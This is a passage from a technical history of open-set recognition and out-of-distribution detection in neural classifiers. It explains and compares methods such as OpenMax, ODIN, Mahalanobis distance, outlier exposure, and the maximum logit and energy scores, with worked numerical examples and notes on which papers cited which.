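These are reasons to think that no set of outside images will ever be complete, but an incomplete set may still help. Boult's group itself trained on outside images in 2018 with its entropic open-set loss. *LORD Leveraging Open Set Recognition with Unknown Data* (2023) treats such background data as a normal, if expensive, resource and reports that artificial mixtures of images can replace it.

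### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's 2015 paper brought open-set recognition to deep networks with a replacement for softmax called OpenMax. It uses activations, the raw numbers a network produces for each class just before softmax. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the activations for "hammerhead" and for other sharks and large fish. An unrelated image may raise only the "hammerhead" activation, so the whole pattern gives more information than the largest activation alone.

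The preparation uses only the training images that the network classifies correctly:

1. For each class, average the activation patterns of its images. This gives the class mean.
2. Measure the distance of each of those images from its class mean.
3. Take the largest distances, 20 per class in the main experiments, and fit a Weibull distribution to them. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, recommends this family of curves for such tails. The fitted curve F(d) rises from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for the class.

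For a new image, OpenMax then revises the scores:

4. Rank the classes by activation and take the top α, with α = 10 in the experiments. Multiply the activation of the class ranked i by 1 − ((α − i)/α) F(d), where d is the image's distance from that class's mean.
5. Add up everything that step 4 removed and make it the activation of a new class, "unknown".
6. Apply softmax to all the classes, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

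Step 4 uses F(d), as the paper's text describes. The paper's printed algorithm has 1 − F(d) instead, which would penalise the images closest to the class mean.

Suppose a ten-class network outputs activations of 10 and 6 for an image's top two classes and 0 for the other eight, and F(d) is 0.5 for both top classes. The multipliers are 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 for the first class and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 for the second.

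| Class | Activation | Revised activation | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5.5 | 98% | 19% |
| Second | 6 | 3.6 | 2% | 3% |
| Other eight together | 0 each | 0 each | under 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Unknown | none | 6.9 | none | 77% |

Softmax is 98% sure of the first class, while OpenMax rejects the image.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They used 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 from ImageNet categories that the classifier had never seen, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are unrecognizable to people but which networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of about 4 percentage points. It was much better at rejecting fooling images than real unknown objects, so the gain on photographs alone may be smaller. Some of its mistakes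 were on objects similar to known classes. For example, it labelled a subway train "streetcar" with probability 0.64, higher than softmax's 0.52.

Bendale and Boult still suggest using outside data, in the form of some sample unknown images, to help set α, the number of tail distances and the final threshold.

Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk. The proof applies to the space of activations, so OpenMax can still accept an unknown object whose activations resemble those of a known class. More generally, limiting the volume of the accepted region does not limit the share of unknown inputs that fall inside it, because real unknown inputs are not spread evenly and many may lie close to the known data.

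The method's inventors have since criticized its results. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) called the existing techniques "genuinely insufficient for handling unknown inputs", above all in deep networks. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), which Scheirer and Boult co-wrote, said that OpenMax and a successor introduced in *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Scheirer and colleagues, 2015) had not done much better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier.

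### Open-world recognition

Bendale and Boult had already asked in their 2014 paper what should happen to the rejected inputs. They defined open-world recognition as having three parts: an open-set recogniser that marks some inputs as unknown, a labelling process that sorts those inputs into new classes, and a learning step that adds the classes to the recogniser without retraining it from scratch. Ideally all three would be automatic, but in their work people do the labelling. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) tried to do without human labelling in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*.

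Nearest Non-Outlier represents each class by the mean of its examples. The score of an input for class i is proportional to 1 − dᵢ/τ, where dᵢ is the input's distance to the class mean in a learned space and τ is a cut-off. If no class has a positive score, the system treats the input as unknown. Learning the space took 15 hours for the first 50 classes, but to add a class after that, the system only has to average the newly labelled examples and store the result.

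On ImageNet, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, the method's accuracy was about 74% higher in relative terms than that of a standard nearest-mean classifier, which could not reject any input and so got every unknown image wrong. In a smaller test, adding a softmax threshold to that classifier barely helped, because inputs far from the known classes still got a probability near 1.

In 2009, Chandola and colleagues had distinguished novelty detection from anomaly detection by this same step of adding the new pattern to the model. Open-world recognition is therefore closer to their notion of novelty detection than open-set recognition is.

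### Whom the founders cited

The 2013 paper discusses one-class learning at length, including Schölkopf's one-class support vector machine and its uses in image retrieval, document classification and speech. In that discussion it also cites Tax and Duin's data description and two papers with "novelty detection" in their titles. It mentions density estimates as an alternative but concentrates on linear machines. It also cites face-recognition tests and a 2008 paper on the reject option. It does not cite Chow, Bishop's 1994 paper, Markou and Singh's review, or Chandola and colleagues' survey. It cites the NIST handbook that explains Grubbs's test, but as a source for a t-test.

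Jain and colleagues cite Chow and a comparison of novelty detection methods. *Towards Open World Recognition* cites Markou and Singh and a survey of outlier detection, but its only sentence on novelty and outlier detection says that both have long histories. The OpenMax paper's reference list has one title containing "novelty" and nothing by Chow or Bishop.

The founders of open-set recognition knew the one-class methods well and the older probabilistic work much less. Scheirer and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier formal definition of the problem outside test protocols, although Smyth's probability model with an unknown source was by then twenty years old.

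## Out-of-distribution detection begins as a safety problem, 2016 to 2020

The phrase "out-of-distribution" entered this history through a discussion of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour in badly designed AI systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems about such accidents. One was distributional change, which occurs when a system operates in situations unlike those in its training data.

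### The cleaning robot and the pet

Amodei and colleagues use a cleaning robot as their running example. Harsh cleaning materials that work well on factory floors could do a lot of damage in an office, and a robot that has never encountered a pet might try to wash one with soap. They worried about false confidence as well as the mistakes themselves, because if a medical classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, no doctor will look at the case.

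They described a model that learns from a distribution p₀ and then works on a different one, p*, with few or no labels from p*. It should often perform well on p*, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. This differs slightly from flagging inputs from another distribution, because a speech recogniser that copes with an unfamiliar accent needs no alarm. One experiment they proposed was to train a speech system on a standard dataset and make its confidence reliable on noisy and accented speech, which is a case of covariate shift. The pet is a case of semantic shift, which became the focus of research on OOD detection, according to Yang and colleagues.

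Amodei and colleagues named change detection, anomaly detection, hypothesis testing and transfer learning as relevant fields. The three papers they cited for change and anomaly detection are about changes in signals and time series. They also cited work on "knows what it knows" learning, in which a system may decline to answer.

One tool they discussed applies if only P(X) changes. An engineer can then estimate the error on p* by weighting each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x). But the weights vary enormously unless the two distributions are close, and if the training data contain no pets, there are no pet examples to weight. Another tool, unsupervised risk estimation, is meant to estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled inputs. It could in principle work even where the model's answers are very poor, since the estimate would only have to be large. But it gives one figure for a whole batch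 of inputs, and the robot needs a warning about the particular animal in front of it.

The agenda didn't merge the fields it named. Nine years later, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) still treated distribution shift researchers and AI safety researchers as two communities that should work together more closely.

### Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel published their baseline four months after the agenda, which they cited on the importance of knowing when a model is wrong. Salehi and colleagues credit them with coining "out-of-distribution detection", though Amodei and colleagues had already written of "detecting out-of-distribution failures of a model".

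Hendrycks and Gimpel set two tasks. The first was to predict whether a classifier has mislabelled an input, and the second was to predict whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. They used the MSP for both. In symbols, it is

S(x) = maxₖ p(y = k | x), where p(y = k | x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

Here fₖ(x) is the network's activation for class k. On the first task, the AUROC was 0.97 for MNIST, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. The second task covered images, text and speech, and the results varied much more:

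| Known data | Unknown data | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 0.91 |
| MNIST digits | characters from typefaces | 0.85 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 |
| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 other subjects | 0.95 |
| newspaper sentences | tweets | 0.80 |
| newspaper sentences | weblogs | 0.61 |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 0.85 |

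Hendrycks and Gimpel appear to have kept the two tasks apart by leaving misclassified images out of the second test. In one passage they say that the known side of that test contains only inputs the classifier labelled correctly, but in another they say they used all the test images. The proportions they report fit the first description. Known images make up 49% of the test of CIFAR-10 against random noise but only 43% of the same test for CIFAR-100, where the classifier makes many more mistakes. Removing the misclassified images makes the test easier, because they tend to have low scores, as unknown images do.

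Hendrycks and Gimpel presented the MSP as a baseline and outperformed it in some tests. They extended the network to reconstruct its input, then trained a small scorer to tell clean examples from artificially distorted ones. In one set of speech tests, this raised the average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.97, although the test noises differed from the training noises. The approach resembles outlier exposure, a later method that trains a classifier to be unsure on a collected set of outside examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel also suggested checking whether an input is unusually far from other examples of its predicted class.

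### ODIN

The best-known early improvement on the MSP was ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It changes how the score is computed in two ways, without altering the trained network.

The first change is a temperature T, which divides every activation before softmax:

Sₖ(x; T) = exp(fₖ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T).

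Ordinary softmax has T = 1, and ODIN often uses T = 1,000. The higher temperature addresses a weakness of the MSP, which depends mostly on the gap between the two highest activations. Suppose a ten-class network gives a photograph of a dog activations of 12 for "dog", 10 for "cat" and 0 for everything else, and gives an unknown image 6 for one class and 0 for the other nine. The MSP is 0.88 for the dog and 0.98 for the unknown image, so it ranks them in the wrong order. At T = 1,000 the scores are 0.1010 and 0.1005, so the dog ranks higher and a threshold between the two scores can separate them.

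This is because at a high temperature the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest activation and the others. That gap is 10.9 for the dog and 6 for the unknown image. Liang, Li and Srikant show the same pattern in a real dog photograph, where the activations for "dog" and "cat" are close together and those for the vehicles are far lower. Later detectors such as the maximum logit and the energy score also use the activations before softmax.

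The second change is to adjust the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)),

where S(x; T) is the largest of the probabilities Sₖ(x; T). Each pixel value moves by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score. An attacker making an adversarial example does roughly the opposite, changing pixels so as to lower the probability of the correct class. The adjustment raises log S by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Liang, Li and Srikant found that these gradients tend to be larger for known images, so known images gain more and the two groups move apart.

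ODIN cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on a DenseNet network trained on CIFAR-10, with crops from TinyImageNet as the unknown images. With a Wide ResNet network instead, the FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4%.

Liang, Li and Srikant improved these results by choosing T and ε separately for each unknown dataset, using 1,000 of its images. The designer of a real system does not have 1,000 samples of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) pointed out that the original method uses a separate value of ε for each unknown dataset in the benchmark, and instead chose ε using only known images.

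### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, set out to fix the overconfidence of softmax far from the training data. They went back one step in the network, to the features f(x), the numbers from which it computes its activations. The method has three steps:

1. Average the features of each class's training images. This gives a class mean μ_c.
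2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together. It records how much each feature varies around its class mean, and which features vary together.
3. Score a new input by its distance to the nearest class mean:

M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance, so familiar inputs score higher. The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 9 and 1, a deviation of 3 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first feature and 9 in the second.

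Lee and colleagues justified the choice by noting that if the features of every class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, Bayes' theorem gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. A softmax classifier may therefore have learned features that fit this description, even though its output discards the distances. Those distances can reveal an input that is far from every class. For Chow's two classes, with means 0 and 4 and standard deviation 1, M is −4 for the ambiguous input at 2 and −36 for the input at 10, which Chow's rule accepted with near certainty.

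Up to constants, M is the logarithm of the density of the nearest class. The method therefore resembles Bishop's 1994 density threshold, but uses the features of a trained network instead of the raw inputs. OpenMax had also measured distances to class means, in activation space, three years before this method.

Lee and colleagues added an ODIN-style adjustment of the image and combined the distances from several layers of the network. Their results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the unknown images, show how much these additions mattered:

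| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| with adjusted image | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| with several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| with both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The distance alone did worse than ODIN. Lee and colleagues had also tuned the layer weights and the size of the adjustment on samples of the unknown data, so they repeated the tests after tuning on adversarial images instead. In the hardest case, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against SVHN, the FPR95 of the full Mahalanobis method rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. ODIN's rose from 37.3% to 87.8%, worse than the plain MSP at 79.7%. Adversarial images were evidently an exception to Liang, Li and Srikant's earlier report that the choice of tuning images appeared unimportant.

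The ranking did not hold up elsewhere either. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) tuned all methods on random noise and used the Mahalanobis distance in the last layer only. ODIN's two changes worked best on large collections of full-size photographs. In 2025 Li and colleagues still counted the MSP among the most competitive scores. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it with dogs, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required features that separate cats from dogs, so the dogs were close to the cats in the network's feature space.

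### One whole dataset against another

The best results for ODIN and the Mahalanobis score are due to a new way of testing, which took the unknown images from other datasets instead of from classes held out of training. Roady and colleagues describe this choice of unknown images as the usual difference between OOD and open-set tests.

The new convention was convenient because anyone could download CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whereas earlier anomaly detection work with deep classifiers had often relied on low-quality or proprietary data, according to Salehi and colleagues. It also suited methods like ODIN that work on an already trained network, since researchers could use an ordinary ten-class classifier without retraining it on six classes. To add another test, they only needed another dataset. Liang, Li and Srikant used two sets of random noise and five sets of natural images, which they made from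 three collections by cropping or shrinking the images to 32 pixels square.

The founding papers were not strict about it. Hendrycks and Gimpel used whole datasets for images but held back classes for newsgroups and Reuters stories. Liang, Li and Srikant tried a class split too, in a less prominent experiment. They trained a DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the remaining 20 as unknown. Here are the results next to those for the same network against TinyImageNet crops:

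| Unknown images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (cropped) | 72.9% | 22.7% |
| the other 20 CIFAR-100 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

ODIN lost almost all of its advantage when the unknown images came from the same collection as the known ones. Liang, Li and Srikant attributed this to the similarity of the two sets, and they had also found that detection generally gets harder as the known and unknown data become more alike. They reported the result in the paper that introduced ODIN, so anyone comparing ODIN with open-set methods could have seen that the choice of test mattered at least as much as the choice of score. Later work examined the flaws of the testing convention in detail.

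### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihood

All these scores need a classifier, whereas Bishop's density threshold needs only an estimate of p(x). By 2018 his approach looked practical for images, because deep generative models could learn a density over thousands of pixel values. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea, citing Bishop's paper as a source.

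They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each pixel value under the model. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images took 3.464 bits per dimension, while SVHN house numbers took only 2.389. An image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigned a typical house number a likelihood roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image, so a rule that flags images with low likelihood would not flag the house numbers.

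The same result appeared with two other kinds of generative model and with other pairs of datasets. For example, a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits. Averaging five models did not remove the effect. Choi and Jang had independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow in the same year. A model trained on SVHN, however, did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

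Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the spread of the pixel values. For a training distribution p* and another distribution q with the same mean x₀, they approximated the difference in average log-likelihood as

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)},

where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. In the version of Glow they analysed, log p curves downwards around the mean, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance. In their words, it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. As a check, they made images greyer, which shrinks the variance, and the likelihood rose.

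A simpler case shows why a better model might not fix this. Suppose the 3,072 values of an image are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model matches this distribution exactly. The log-density of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is about 3,072 for a typical image and zero for a blank image with every value at the mean. The blank image therefore has a density about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical image, although practically no image from this distribution looks like it. Glow similarly gave its highest likelihoods to images of a single colour.

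The finding seriously weakened the case for thresholding p(x) on raw images, and it showed that Bishop's rule depended on the assumption that unknown inputs are spread evenly. If they aren't, a detector needs the ratio p(x | unknown) / p(x), which p(x) alone does little to determine. Images of house numbers, for example, are concentrated where the density of CIFAR-10 is high. Li and colleagues made the same objection in 2025 and found that diffusion models, a newer kind of generative model, could still fail badly as detectors.

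Density estimation continued in other forms. The Mahalanobis score, from the same year, is a density in feature space, and Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledged that generative models could detect unknown inputs with other measures or with outlier exposure. But even in feature space, a more accurate density does not guarantee a better detector. Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to a trained network's ImageNet features. As they deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix, detection steadily improved.

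### What the founding papers cited

The reference lists of these five papers have little in common with the literature on rejection, novelty and open sets:

| Paper | Novelty detection | Reject option | Open-set recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | none | none | none |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | none | none | none |
| Liang, Li and Srikant | a 2014 review | Chow (1970) | none |
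| Lee and colleagues | one 2018 paper, with authors in common | none | none |
| Nalisnick and colleagues | Bishop (1994) and a 2018 workshop paper | Herbei and Wegkamp (2006) | none |

None of the five papers cites an open-set paper, although OpenMax was already in print and dealt with the same overconfident softmax. Five papers are too few to represent the field, and a missing citation doesn't prove that the researchers hadn't read the work. Hendrycks and Gimpel even suggested that future detectors might distinguish a "known-unknown" from an "unknown-unknown", terms that the OpenMax paper also used. Lee and colleagues also proposed adding a new class to a trained network by averaging the class's features and updating the covariance. Nearest Non-Outlier had added classes by averaging in 2014, under the name "open-world recognition".

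Some of the citations that do appear are misleading. Liang, Li and Srikant list Chow's 1970 paper among works on detecting out-of-distribution examples in low dimensions, but Chow's rule addresses only ambiguity between known classes. Nalisnick and colleagues mention "open set recognition" once and cite Herbei and Wegkamp's *Classification with Reject Option* for it.

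## Methods found more than once, 2018 to 2022

OOD papers seldom cited open-set papers, and vice versa, so we would expect different groups to have invented some of the same methods. Salehi and colleagues say this happened with the idea of training a detector on outside images. The idea was called outlier exposure in OOD detection and "background modeling" in open-set recognition, and a very similar idea was called semi-supervised anomaly detection. In their account, researchers in each field thought the idea was new.

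Deciding whether a method was found more than once requires a test for when two methods are the same. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) defines two scores as equivalent if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Equivalent scores put all inputs in the same order, so they have the same AUROC and FPR95 on any data. Two training losses that differ only by a constant are also equivalent, because training takes the same steps with either.

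### One loss in three papers

The oldest of the relevant losses is one that Salehi and colleagues leave out of their example. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added a penalty to a classifier's usual loss. The penalty applies to outside examples and grows as the classifier's probabilities for them depart from uniform, meaning 1/K for each of K classes. In November 2018, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed the "entropic open-set loss" for open-set recognition. Hendrycks and colleagues followed a month later with outlier exposure. For an outside example x with class probabilities pₖ(x), the three penalties are:

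- Confidence loss (2017): −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x) − log K
- Entropic open-set loss (2018): −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x)
- Outlier exposure (2018): −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x)

With three classes and probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the first penalty is 0.93 and the second and third are both 2.03. When all three probabilities are equal, the first penalty falls to its minimum of 0 and the other two fall to their minimum of 1.10. The first is always log 3 lower than the others, so all three are the same loss, apart from how much weight each group gave to the outside examples.

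Hendrycks and colleagues credited the loss to the 2017 paper but did not cite Dhamija and colleagues. Dhamija and colleagues cited neither the 2017 paper nor Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline.

The groups got their outside examples from different sources. Lee and colleagues first tried real images, training a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN house numbers as the outside data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the share of house numbers it rejected rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but the share of scene photographs it rejected fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a second network to generate artificial examples just outside the known data, which raised the rejection of scenes from 14.0% to 39.1% in a similar test.

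Hendrycks and colleagues went back to real images but used a far more varied set, drawn from 80 million small pictures from the web. These raised the MSP's average AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 0.893 to 0.978. In a direct comparison, generated examples raised the AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.896, and adding real ones brought it to 0.972. The generator was at some disadvantage because they had not retuned it for each test set, as its inventors did. Variety also mattered more than size. Detection improved as they increased the number of outside classes from 10 to 30, and barely changed after that.

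Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, with Latin letters as outside data, and tested it on Devanagari characters. At a threshold that accepted 1% of the Devanagari characters, the network trained with the new loss accepted and correctly classified 96% of the digits, compared with 8% for an ordinary network. For CIFAR-10, they used half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 as outside data and tested on house numbers. But at a threshold that accepted 10% of the house numbers, the network trained with the new loss correctly classified 62% of known images, compared with 65% for an ordinary network.

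Training with the same loss on the same known classes improved the detection of house numbers as unknowns in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, where the AUROC rose from 0.918 to 0.984, but slightly worsened it in Dhamija and colleagues' tests. The networks and measures also differed, but the most likely explanation is the choice of outside images.

### Labelled anomalies

The anomaly-detection method is less similar. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, wanted to use a few anomalies that an expert had already labelled. Their method, Deep SAD, has no known classes to be unsure about. It extends Deep SVDD, a neural-network version of support vector data description, in which a network φ learns to map normal inputs close to a fixed centre c. If d² = ‖φ(x) − c‖² is the squared distance of an input from the centre, its cost in training is

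- d² for an unlabelled input, which is probably normal,
- ηd² for an input labelled normal, and
- η/d² for an input labelled anomalous,

where η sets the weight of the labels. With η = 1, an anomaly at a squared distance of 0.25 costs 4, and one at a squared distance of 4 costs 0.25, so training pushes anomalies outwards. The detection score is the distance from the centre.

Ruff and colleagues cited outlier exposure only in a list of recent work on deep anomaly detection. They traced their own approach to older methods that learn from labelled anomalies, including one that Görnitz and colleagues published in 2013. Deep SAD shares an idea with outlier exposure but uses a different loss. Researchers were still working with Deep SAD in 2026, when *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* extended a statistical test for detected anomalies from Deep SVDD to Deep SAD.

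Detection improved when Ruff and colleagues drew the labelled anomalies from more classes, much as it had when Hendrycks and colleagues used more varied outside images.

### The maximum logit, twice

"Logit" is another name for an activation. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest one as a detection score:

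S(x) = maxₖ fₖ(x).

The concern was with classifiers that have hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. A clear photograph of a dog may produce high activations for several similar breeds. Softmax then divides the probability among them, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is low even though the image is familiar, while the largest activation stays high.

On CIFAR-10, the new score raised the average AUROC from 0.9008 to 0.9022. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average from 0.760 to 0.858. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On photographs of unfamiliar kinds of scene, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Hendrycks and colleagues presented the formula as a strong baseline whose value had not been apparent on small test sets, and did not claim that it was mathematically innovative.

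Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, proposed the same formula for open-set recognition, calling it the "maximum logit score", but for a different reason. A network computes the activation for class k as wₖ · F, where F is the image's feature vector and wₖ holds the weights of that class. Unknown images tend to produce an F of smaller magnitude, as Dhamija and colleagues had noticed in 2018. In an ordinary digit network, the average magnitude was 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari characters. A smaller magnitude means smaller activations, but softmax discards much of this information because it depends only on the differences between activations.

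Vaze and colleagues cited the outlier exposure paper and the paper on the energy score, which is closely related to the maximum logit, but they did not cite the 2019 paper. They labeled the maximum logit "Ours" in one of their results tables. In their survey's table of notable methods, Salehi and colleagues listed the maximum logit under open-set recognition with the 2021 date. The table omits the 2019 paper, although Hendrycks is a co-author of the survey.

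The work in 2021 mostly added evidence. On CIFAR-10 with six known and four unknown classes, replacing the MSP with the maximum logit raised the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.936. There is little crowding among six classes, so the 2019 explanation cannot fully account for this gain. Better training helped more than changing the score. On TinyImageNet, changing the score raised the AUROC from 0.689 to 0.696, and longer training with better techniques then raised it to 0.830.

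### The energy score

Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score for OOD detection in 2020. With the sign chosen so that familiar inputs score higher, it is

S(x) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times as large. The energy score therefore lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus log K. More exactly, it equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the MSP. Here are four inputs to a classifier with three classes:

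| Input | Activations | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (known, two similar classes) | 10, 9, 0 | 0.73 | 10 | 10.31 |
| B (unknown) | 5, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 5 | 5.01 |
| C | 6, 6, 6 | 0.33 | 6 | 7.10 |
| D | 6.5, 0, 0 | 0.997 | 6.5 | 6.50 |

The MSP ranks the unknown input B above the known input A, while the maximum logit and the energy score rank them correctly. These two scores are near variants and disagree only about C and D, because C has three large activations instead of one. With three classes, they can order two inputs differently only if the inputs' largest activations are within log 3 ≈ 1.1 of each other. With 1,000 classes the limit is 6.9, so the choice of score may matter more.

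Vaze and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.951 for the maximum logit and 0.919 for the energy score on a standard set of OOD tests for CIFAR-10. They took the energy result from earlier papers but computed the maximum logit result with a strong, carefully trained classifier, so most of the gap may well come from the training.

Later researchers have kept trying to use the logits below the maximum. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises the maximum logit for ignoring them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) combined the largest logit with several others, chosen for each network, and reduced the FPR95 on ImageNet by 6.73%.

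### Nearest neighbours in feature space

Another pair of methods measures how far an input lies from the closest training examples. In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020), Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen took features from a network already trained on ImageNet and scored the strangeness of an image by its average squared distance to its k nearest training images:

(1/k) Σⱼ ‖f(x) − f(xⱼ)‖², summed over the k nearest.

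Sun, Ming and colleagues brought the approach to OOD detection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). They rescaled every feature vector to length one, giving z(x) = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and used only the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour:

S(x) = −‖z(x) − z(x₍ₖ₎)‖.

The two scores are close variants, but they can rank inputs differently. Suppose k is 2, all features already have length one, and the nearest neighbours are at distances 0.1 and 0.3 for input A and 0.2 and 0.25 for input B. The first score, the average squared distance, is 0.050 for A and 0.051 for B, so A ranks as slightly more familiar. The second score, the distance to the second-nearest neighbour, is 0.3 for A and 0.25 for B, so B ranks as more familiar.

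Sun and colleagues cited the 2020 paper and described their contribution as moving from one normal class to a classifier with many classes. They also compared the score with the Mahalanobis distance, which assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution. On ImageNet, dropping that assumption lowered the FPR95 by about 25 percentage points.

Nearest-neighbour scores are another form of Bishop's density threshold. If k of n training points lie within a distance r of an input, the density there is roughly k/(n × the volume of a ball of radius r), so for a fixed k, a larger r means a lower density. Salehi and colleagues list a novelty detector from 2020, CSI, which multiplies an input's cosine similarity to its nearest training example by the length of its feature vector. For vectors of length one, ranking by cosine similarity is the same as ranking by distance, so CSI differs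 from Sun and colleagues' score with k = 1 only in also using the vector's length.

### Softmax response

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv let a network abstain when its "softmax response", maxₖ p(y = k | x), is below a threshold. This score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed a year earlier. Both papers apply Chow's 1957 rule to a network's estimated probabilities.

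Geifman and El-Yaniv contributed a way to choose the threshold. Their procedure takes a target error rate and a confidence level, and guarantees with that confidence that the error rate on accepted inputs stays below the target. On ImageNet, they guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the correct label would be among the network's top five predictions for at least 98% of accepted images, while accepting almost 60% of all images. The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the data used to set the threshold, so it does not cover unknown classes.

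### What detectors trained on outside data estimate

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for a common structure behind the methods that train on outside data. They started with the plainest possible detector, a network that learns to tell known inputs from outside ones. If a share π of the training inputs is known, the ideal network outputs

r(x) = π p(x | known) / (π p(x | known) + (1 − π) p(x | outside)).

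Dividing through by the numerator gives

r(x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × p(x | outside)/p(x | known)).

So r ranks all inputs in the same order as the density ratio p(x | known)/p(x | outside). Changing π changes the values of r but not the order. If the outside data are uniform noise, the order is the same as ranking by the density that Bishop thresholds. Bitterwolf and colleagues see this as a reason why densities work poorly on images, because learning to recognise noise teaches a network little about other photographs.

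A classifier adds a second quantity, m(x), the highest class probability given that the input is known. Outlier exposure combines the two. Suppose that a share r of the training examples at some point x is known and the rest are outside examples with a target of 1/K for every class. The best the network can do is to output the average target,

r(x) p(k | x, known) + (1 − r(x))/K.

The largest of these probabilities is the detection score. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out the ideal scores of several methods in this way:

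- r for a detector that learns to tell known from outside inputs, for the energy score after training on outside data, and for a classifier with an extra "background" class if the score is one minus that class's probability.
- r × m for a classifier with a background class if the score is the largest probability among the known classes.
- r × (m − 1/K) + 1/K for outlier exposure, and therefore also for the entropic open-set loss.

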